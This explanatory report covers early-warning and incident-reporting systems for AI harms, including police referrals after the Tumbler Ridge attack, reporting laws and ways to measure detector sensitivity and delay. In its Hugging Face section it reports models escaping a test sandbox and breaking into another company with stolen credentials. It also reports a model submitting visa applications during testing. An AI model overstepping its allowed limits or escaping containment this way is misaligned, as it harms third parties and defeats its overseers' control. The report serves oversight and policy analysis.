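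The levels describe evidence, so a company using them would still have to assign people to each one. Its research staff might handle level 1, and it might tell the product owner at level 2, an executive at level 3, and customers and the government at level 4. It would need to work out whom to call before an alert reached level 5.

The scale works better for a single product than for AI as a whole. The institute says that all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments, academic research and products in use. The search on X for scheming found hundreds of incidents involving many products, which would arguably put the world at level 3 permanently. A level that never changes doesn't help a company decide what to do today. But if one coding tool moved from level 1 to level 2 in a week, its product owner would have learned something new.

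The scale also covers only loss of control, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice while working as designed, or to a person who uses a chatbot to plan violence. The most closely examined decision so far in the second kind of case is one that OpenAI made in June 2025.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

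In a letter dated 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the company's decision to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. They found a breach, and OpenAI closed the account. But based on what they could see at the time, the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a referral.

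The software had therefore raised a correct alert about eight months before the attack, and people had read it. More sensitive classifiers would not have helped with this account at that point, because the decision depended on the threshold and how the reviewers applied it.

That threshold was hard to meet, because someone thinking about an attack may tell a chatbot how they feel without giving a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible to allow for this, and that mental health and behavioural experts now helped assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account.

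O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that some of the work came before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have used the new criteria to recheck accounts it had already banned for violence, and this one might have come up again. O'Leary mentioned no such check in the letter. Any company that lowers its threshold should review the cases it closed under the old one, starting with the most serious.

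The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account and gave its details to the police. OpenAI's system for finding banned users who return had not caught it. O'Leary promised to strengthen the system, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodically review the thresholds at which software flags possible violence.

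A ban can make later warning signs harder to see. While an account is open, a reviewer can compare this week's messages with last week's. Once it is closed, the person may talk to nobody, or to another chatbot whose provider knows nothing about the earlier flag. A company should still close a dangerous account, but when it bans someone for violence, it should also decide whether to make a referral.

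British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, the suit is about the company's failure to notify the authorities. The province alleges that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP is Canada's federal police force, which also polices many of its towns. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the provincial government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

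The allegation about the telephone call would be hard to prove, because a call in June 2025 would have had to lead the police to do something that still mattered the following February. Without seeing the conversations, the public can't tell whether the reviewers misjudged strong evidence or correctly applied a bad rule to weak evidence. The number of similar accounts also matters. Failing to refer them would look like a serious mistake if there were five, but if there were 50,000, the reviewers had little chance of picking out the right one, and the police would have struggled too.

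### Should companies call the police sooner?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser criteria have changed its behaviour. OpenAI also didn't say which countries' police received the referrals, or how many led to arrests or charges.

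The number is far smaller than that of OpenAI's reports about child sexual abuse. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and software can recognise known images by comparing them with a database. Neither is true of a conversation that sounds threatening, so reviewers have to judge what a stranger intends to do, and OpenAI decides what to do next under its own policy.

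The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police can check things that the company can't. A reviewer sees only what someone typed, while an officer may be able to find out whether that person owns a gun, has threatened somebody before, or has a neighbour who is already worried. If the company has to establish a credible plan before it calls, the people with the least information make the judgement. A needless visit from the police is also usually much less bad than a murder.

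But a referral can lead to detention, not just a visit. OpenAI claimed that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. Rijo describes one of them, about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who had allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

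His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious omission, because a message's meaning can depend on the reply before it. To take an invented example, "I'd do it tonight" would mean something different after a question about killing someone than after a suggestion for the next scene of a story. The case may turn out to be a murder that OpenAI helped prevent or a wrongful arrest, so it is weak support for either side until a court has heard the evidence.

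The effect of lowering a threshold depends on the extra cases it adds, which are usually weaker than the existing ones. Suppose a company refers 200 accounts a quarter, and 40 of them belong to people who would have attacked someone. It lowers its threshold, refers 2,000 accounts, and catches 50 such people. Overall precision has fallen from 20% to 2.5%, but the more important figure is for the 1,800 added referrals. Only 10 of those were real, or one in 180. Preventing ten attacks might well justify 1,790 unnecessary conversations on a doorstep. It would be much harder to justify 1,790 arrests. (These numbers are invented too.)

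A company can't choose how the police respond to a referral, because that depends on the force that receives it. The same conversation might lead to a welfare visit in one country and a long detention in another. A company that refers users all over the world should take this into account, because a single worldwide threshold would harm innocent people much more in some countries than in others.

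Police officers can suffer from alert fatigue too. If only one referral in 180 is real, the company would be passing its false-alarm problem on to the police, who may start to discount messages from AI companies as they do faulty burglar alarms.

Privacy is the other main objection. For every referral, someone has read a private conversation and passed it to the state, and with a lower threshold people will read more of them. Some users might then stop asking for help. A new mother with frightening, unwanted thoughts about hurting her baby may be in no danger of acting on them, and may confide in a chatbot because she is ashamed to tell a doctor. If she believes the chatbot could report her, she may tell no one. How often this would happen is hard to measure, because there is no record of the people who keep quiet.

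OpenAI was probably right to stop expecting users to state a target, means and time before it refers them to police, since real attackers often won't. The case for lowering the threshold much further is weaker while nobody outside the company knows how its current referrals turn out. A reasonable approach would be to have human experts review many more accounts, use reversible measures such as pauses and offers of support for most of them, and reserve police referrals for cases where the experts see a real danger to someone.

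Better evidence could come from the Community Safety Reports that OpenAI has promised to publish every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or their outcomes. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found a genuine threat, and the next most useful would be the time from the first flag to the referral.

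### What the law requires

Reporting laws for advanced AI mainly cover what companies must tell regulators about their models, so they would not have settled whether to report a user to the police in the Tumbler Ridge case.

The table covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, as of December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
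| Deadline | "Without undue delay", with 2 to 15 days in the code of practice | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour notice | State officials |

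The European deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must follow their first report with updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it, and the root cause. This arrangement sensibly lets a company report an incident before it fully understands it.

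The American laws require less and apply to fewer events. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

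None of the four describes a user who talks to a chatbot about violence and later kills eight people. California's 24-hour rule doesn't cover this case either, because it applies only to incidents that already meet the definition. Under these laws, the company therefore decides whether to call the police about a user.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the threshold for reporting is much too high, since a report requires little more than a date and a short summary. They also point out that officials would hear about a disaster with 50 casualties anyway. Officials would learn more if the law covered serious failures that happened to do little damage, and a case in July 2026 showed how easily the law can miss such a failure.

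### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attacker was a combination of its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable OpenAI model it had not released.

OpenAI had been testing how good the models were at hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Its only connection was to an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face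 might have the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. According to the report, OpenAI had earlier missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

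California law may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. KQED says it didn't, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less certain. They consider the law's fourth category, which doesn't depend on injury, and the breach would qualify under it only if three conditions were met.

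- The models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get round its controls or monitoring. They did evade the controls, but they may have been using every available means to finish the task without trying to hide anything.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. It arguably did, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack within a closed environment, not their willingness to deceive it or attack a real company.
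- The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

This closer reading is more convincing than a blanket exclusion for tests, because the law excludes only tests designed to draw out the deception in question. KQED may still be right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but the third condition is a better reason. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

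The conditions are also circular. A company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and whether the event points to catastrophic risk, before it knows whether it must report, but officials would need a report to investigate those questions. Arnold and Llerena suggest basing the duty on facts that are easier to establish, such as whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or revealed a security failure. A company could send a simple notice while still dealing with the problem and a full account later. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies that look hardest for problems don't suffer for finding them.

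The breach also fits awkwardly into the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. It began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but it measurably harmed another company, which is one of the marks of level 4. A company that used the scale to decide whom to call would need a rule for such cases, and the sensible one is to go by the event's most serious feature. Hugging Face's staff had to deal with the same break-in whether the models were in testing or on sale.

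### Twenty visa applications

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reported that the Trump administration's new framework for overseeing advanced models gave companies no way to publicly report real-world incidents that models caused before release.

A month later, on 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. The next day, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that, in response to Anthropic's disclosures, the White House would require AI companies to disclose incidents of this kind. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as the first "action" of the White House's AI task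 force.

Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, says that companies must also remedy the incidents, and that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The demand appears to cover less harmful events than California's law does, since nobody was hurt and the applications were unsuccessful. But the task force's statement named no penalty for companies that don't comply and no means of enforcement.

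A duty to disclose would have done little to speed up this warning. The State Department heard about the May application more than four months after the model submitted it, and about the August ones after roughly five to ten weeks. Anthropic had started reviewing old transcripts in July, so the 19 applications in August came after it knew that its models could misbehave online during tests. A monitor that checked for outgoing forms as the tests ran could have stopped the first of those applications.

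### When does the clock start?

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident start when the company discovers it, so they don't limit the time before discovery, which an early warning system is supposed to shorten. Suppose a fault starts harming people on 1 March and the company discovers it on 1 May. A report to California on 15 May would meet the 15-day deadline, even though it came 75 days after the harm began.

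Counting the reporting deadline from discovery is fair, because nobody can report what they don't know. But a company that looks less carefully then has fewer deadlines to meet. A law can reduce this incentive by also requiring companies to look for incidents. The European code does so to some extent, and this is the part of these rules that comes closest to early warning. Signatories must monitor outside sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report incidents.

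The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for the largest AI developers, distinguishes reporting an incident from sharing information. Reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of a qualifying event, while sharing can be informal and continuous, and may include early findings from a company's own tests. NIST's slides for a government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe the purpose of sharing as collective learning and prevention, with information passing in several directions among companies, researchers and governments.

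Early warning to outsiders depends mostly on this second kind of communication. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had no incident that clearly met a legal definition, but it had evidence that its models were escaping from test environments. It could have sent a short message saying only that to other developers and to the sites its models were most likely to reach, and asked them to watch for unusual automated traffic. Such a message would have required far less certainty than a formal report, and OpenAI could have withdrawn it if the evidence proved wrong.

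Sharing alerts with competitors is voluntary, and a company may prefer not to tell them that it has lost control of a test. It can still set itself stricter deadlines that start with the first credible alert. For example, a reviewer might have an hour to reach the product owner about a severe case, and the owner four hours to limit the harm or explain in writing why not. If the owner does neither, the alert goes to an executive automatically. The right times depend on the product, but the company has to choose them before an alert arrives, so that pressure to protect a launch doesn't influence the choice.

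## How can anyone test whether a warning system works?

A company that has chosen its thresholds, reviewers and deadlines still doesn't know whether its warning system catches most incidents, or catches them soon enough. The usual test is to run a detector on examples that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, and count how many it gets right. This doesn't measure how early a warning comes, and a warning is useful only if it arrives while somebody can still reduce the harm.

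A phone-fraud example in Provost's slides *Activity Monitoring* (2001) shows the difference between accurate labels and timely alarms. A customer usually calls from New York. Early on 10 January, someone in Boston makes three fraudulent calls on the account within six minutes, then two more on the evening of the 11th. A detector that correctly labelled every call at the end of the month would have perfect accuracy but would have prevented none of the fraud. One that raised an alarm after the third Boston call could have prevented the last two.

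### Delay against false alarms

*Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999) proposes judging such detectors with a curve on which each point is one threshold setting. The horizontal axis shows false alarms per week or other unit of time, and the vertical axis shows the benefit of the alarms, which depends on how early they come. A simpler version plots detection delay instead of benefit. Counting false alarms per week is more useful here than a false-positive rate, because a program that rescores an account every minute has far more chances to be wrong than one that scores it daily.

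Here are two invented detectors for faults in a chatbot. One scores conversation logs and the other counts complaints.

| False alarms per week | Average delay, log detector | Average delay, complaint detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| 5 | 30 hours | 24 hours |
| 20 | 4 hours | 18 hours |

Neither detector is better at every setting. Suppose a fault occurs once every ten weeks, each hour of delay costs $1,000, and each false alarm costs $200 to investigate. The complaint detector at five false alarms a week is then cheapest, at $34,000 per ten weeks ($24,000 for the delay and $10,000 for the false alarms). If an hour of delay costs $3,000, the log detector at 20 false alarms a week is cheapest, at $52,000. If the harm becomes irreversible after 12 hours, that log detector setting is the only one in the table that detects a typical fault in time.

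Average detection delays have to include faults that the detector never caught. Otherwise a detector could improve its average by missing the slow, difficult ones. One fair rule is to count the delay for a missed fault as the time until somebody else found it.

### Replaying past incidents

A company can draw this curve by replaying its own past records. The software goes through them one day at a time and uses only what had arrived by that day. If a user complained on Tuesday about a conversation from Saturday, the software must not use the complaint until the replay reaches Tuesday. The baseline must also come only from earlier data, unlike the baseline in the study that dated the surge in deepfakes to March 2022.

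Hindsight can most easily bias a test through the choice of keywords. Anyone testing a system on past complaints about GPT-4o's flattering update would now search for "sycophantic", but the first users to notice may have written that ChatGPT was being weirdly nice. Someone who hasn't read about the incident should choose the search terms. Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2014) took a related approach to disasters by listing words that often appear in relevant tweets across different types of crisis, so the list exists before the next crisis begins.

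A replay should include minor faults drawn at random from the company's records as well as famous incidents. It should also include many ordinary weeks, since a test with only incidents can't measure the false-alarm rate.

Language models add a newer problem because they may already know the outcome. A model trained in 2026 has probably read about the April 2025 update, so it may recognise the episode from a few complaints. The company could use a model whose training data ended before the incident. It could also change the names and dates, though the model may still recognise a well-known story. Even a small classifier can learn from one past flood to treat a town's name as a sign of urgency. *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events* (2020) tries to remove this kind of bias from models that rank disaster tweets.

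A live test avoids most of these errors. For ten days in 2017, TREC, an American series of contests for search software, had entrants' systems process tweets as they were posted. An AI company can similarly run a new detector on current traffic without sending its alerts to anyone, and record when each alert would have gone out. But few serious incidents will happen in ten days, so a company also needs replays.

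### What the disaster-tweet contests found

TREC's Incident Streams contests, which ran from 2018 to 2021, were a large public test of software that picks urgent messages out of a stream. Entrants' systems sorted tweets about earthquakes, floods, shootings and other emergencies, not AI incidents, into 25 types, such as requests for rescue, and scored each one's urgency. Paid assessors supplied the correct labels, covering 136,263 tweets from 98 crises by the end, according to *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End* (Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, 2022).

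The 2019 contest scored alerts from −1 to +1, and Wang, Nulty and Lillis (2021) explain the reasoning in *Transformer-based Multi-task Learning for Disaster Tweet Categorisation*. Half of the score came from urgent tweets and half from the rest. For each urgent tweet, a system scored −1 if it raised no alert and at least 0.3 if it did, with more for identifying the right type. On the other tweets, it lost no points for staying silent. It lost points for a false alert, and more for a run of them, because users would stop trusting the system.

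Software that never raised an alert would therefore have scored −0.5. One entry scored −0.49, almost the same, according to NIST's *TREC-IS 2019-B Notebook Evaluator v2.2*. Another scored −0.33, according to NIST's *TREC-IS 2019-B Notebook Evaluator v2.3*. This second entry did better by accepting some false alerts, but its score of −0.56 on urgent tweets means it caught only 22% to 34% of them. Neither was necessarily the best entry that year.

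By 2021 the organisers were scoring types and urgency separately instead. NIST's *TREC IS 2021b Evaluation Script* shows how badly accuracy can mislead. One entry was 85% accurate at recognising requests for search and rescue. Only 106 of the 55,843 tweets were such requests, so software that flagged nothing would have been 99.8% accurate. The entry flagged 8,159 tweets and found 32 of the requests, so about one flag in 255 was right.

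Wang and Lillis (2021), in *UCD-CS at TREC 2021 Incident Streams Track*, report that their Dublin team's entries had the highest scores on many measures, though no entry was best on all of them. Even the leading teams scored only about 0.3 out of 1 for identifying types of information on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Today's language models would probably do better. None of these scores depended on alert speed, so the results are better evidence about sorting messages than about early warning.

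Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff explain in *Incident Streams 2020* that the organisers considered missing actionable information much worse than showing users some noise. Yet their method could hide misses, because assessors had time to read only a fraction of the tweets and read those that the entries had ranked highest. If every system overlooked a call for help, the assessors never labelled it, so no team lost points for missing it. When the organisers roughly doubled the number of tweets they checked for each crisis, F1 fell in all 13 crises they compared, although the order of the teams barely changed. The contest was therefore more reliable for choosing between systems than for measuring how good any of them was.

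Replays may also make a detector look more precise than it would have been at the time, because noise can disappear from old records. Assessors rated between 33% and 41% of relevant 2021 tweets as high priority or critical, compared with about 15% in earlier years. Buntain and colleagues suggest that urgent tweets may be more likely to remain online long after a crisis, though the assessors' standards may also have changed.

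### Estimating what the system missed

An AI company that checks only its own alerts can't see the incidents that its system missed, and the contest had the same problem. Most companies have nothing like California's collision reports to compare their alerts with, so they have to estimate how many incidents they miss.

The most direct method is to read a random sample of the cases that the system didn't flag. Suppose a shop's detector flags 500 of 100,000 support conversations, and 300 of the flagged conversations contain a real failure. Staff then read 2,000 of the other 99,500 and find four more failures. That rate of 0.2% implies about 199 missed failures, so the detector caught about 300 of 499, a sensitivity of 60%. Because the estimate depends on only four cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 37% to 85%.

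Random audits work for common failures but are nearly useless for rare ones. In the earlier example of a provider with 100 million conversations a day, the two checks together missed about 14 dangerous conversations. An auditor would have to read roughly seven million unflagged conversations to find one of them.

To test for rare dangers, the company can write conversations that should trigger an alert and feed them into the live system without telling the reviewers. This measures the whole process, including how long a person takes to respond. If the system catches 18 of 20, its sensitivity to cases like these is probably between 68% and 99%. But the result applies only to dangers the test writer thought of, written the way the writer imagined them, and real attackers may be less obvious. Someone outside the review team also needs a list of the test cases, so that no one reports an invented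 threat to the police.

Capture-recapture uses real incidents instead. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. A company can treat two sources of reports as the two catches. If the sources are independent, the estimated total is

*N* = (found by source A × found by source B) / found by both

Suppose classifiers find 60 incidents in a month, users report 40, and 24 appear in both lists. The classifiers found 24 of the users' 40, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two lists contain 76 different incidents, so classifiers and users both missed about 24.

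It matters a great deal whether the two sources are independent. In every case in the table below, there are 100 real incidents, of which one source finds 60 and the other finds 40. Only the number of incidents found by both sources changes.

| How the sources are related | Found by both | Estimated total | Actually missed | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24 | 100 | 24 | 24 |
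| Tend to find the same incidents | 36 | 67 | 36 | 3 |
| Tend to find different incidents | 12 | 200 | 12 | 112 |

The problem in the middle row is the most likely one for AI. Classifiers and users both notice obvious failures more easily, so the overlap is too large and the company concludes that it has missed almost nothing. The problem in the last row could occur if the classifier blocks the harmful answer, which leaves the user with nothing to report. Staff can cause the same error by failing to recognise that a log entry and a complaint describe the same event.

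A third source helps reveal some of these relationships, but it can't reveal incidents that all three miss. It is usually safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. Two incident databases that both rely on news stories would be an especially bad pair.

### What does a quiet period prove?

An audit that finds no incidents still puts an upper limit on how common they are. If the true rate of incidents is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If an audit of 30,000 conversations finds no incidents, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A product with ten million conversations a day could still have up to about 1,000 incidents daily.

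The limit assumes that the auditors would have recognised every incident. If they catch only 60%, the limit rises to 5/*n*. It also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 30,000 conversations came from 1,000 people, and the failure depends mainly on who is talking, the company effectively has closer to 1,000 cases and a limit of 0.3%.

Likewise, a company could go twelve weeks without an incident even if incidents happen every four weeks on average. After changing its safeguards, it should wait much longer than that before attributing a lack of incidents to the change.

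### Warnings that prevent their own incidents

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose an alert suggests that a new update makes a chatbot give wrong drug doses, and engineers withdraw the update within the hour. No patient is harmed, so the records show an alert but no incident. If the company tunes its detector on those records, it will train the detector to ignore similar faults.

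Engineers can judge an alert by whether the fault existed, rather than by whether anyone got hurt. They can run the withdrawn version on a separate computer, ask it the same medical questions, and see whether the doses are wrong. They should write down beforehand what result would confirm the alert, because otherwise a company could claim that every false alarm was a disaster it had averted.

A warning system is much harder to test when the danger is a person. If the police visit a user who then harms nobody, the company can't find out what would have happened without the visit. It can record what the police found, such as a weapon or a written plan, but some cases will stay uncertain, and the company should count them separately instead of calling them successes.

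### Drills

A system can detect an incident and still fail because nobody acts. A drill tests for this by sending a realistic alert and measuring what people do. The alert might arrive at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when the product owner is asleep and the only engineer on duty has never withdrawn an update. The useful results are how long it took to reach someone with authority, whether that person had the necessary access, and how long the harmful feature would have stayed on. Staff should carry out as much of the response as they safely can, using a copy of the product if necessary, because people often skip the awkward steps when they only talk through a plan.

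Emergency agencies have tested their systems with invented social media posts. *On Using Synthetic Social Media Stimuli in an Emergency Preparedness Functional Exercise* (2015) describes an exercise in which the public information officer took charge of filtering the posts and passing them on. But requests for resources were outside that officer's responsibilities, so a useful post could reach someone whose job didn't include dealing with it. An AI company could easily have the same gap between its support staff and its engineers.

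### What should operators publish?

An operator should publish at least the following figures every quarter, because outsiders can't judge a warning system from the number of incidents it caught. The examples are invented.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Exposure, and how much of it the system checked | 1 billion conversations, 900 million checked |
| False alarms per week, and precision | 160 a week, with 20% of alerts real |
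| Estimated sensitivity, with the method and range | 60% (37% to 85%), from a random audit |
| Detection delay | Median 9 hours, with the slowest tenth over 6 days |
| Incidents that people outside the company noticed first | 31 |
| Results of drills | Staff switched off the feature within an hour in 3 of 4 |

A company could make any one of these measures look good by neglecting another. For example, it could eliminate false alarms by hardly ever raising an alert, but the system's sensitivity would fall. The company should also state how it defines an incident and say when that definition changes.

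Some companies will object that these figures would help attackers. A breakdown by type of misuse might, since it would show which types the system usually misses. An overall figure would help them little, so a company could publish that and show the breakdown privately to an outside auditor. The auditor could also write the planted cases, so that the people who built the detector don't design its test.
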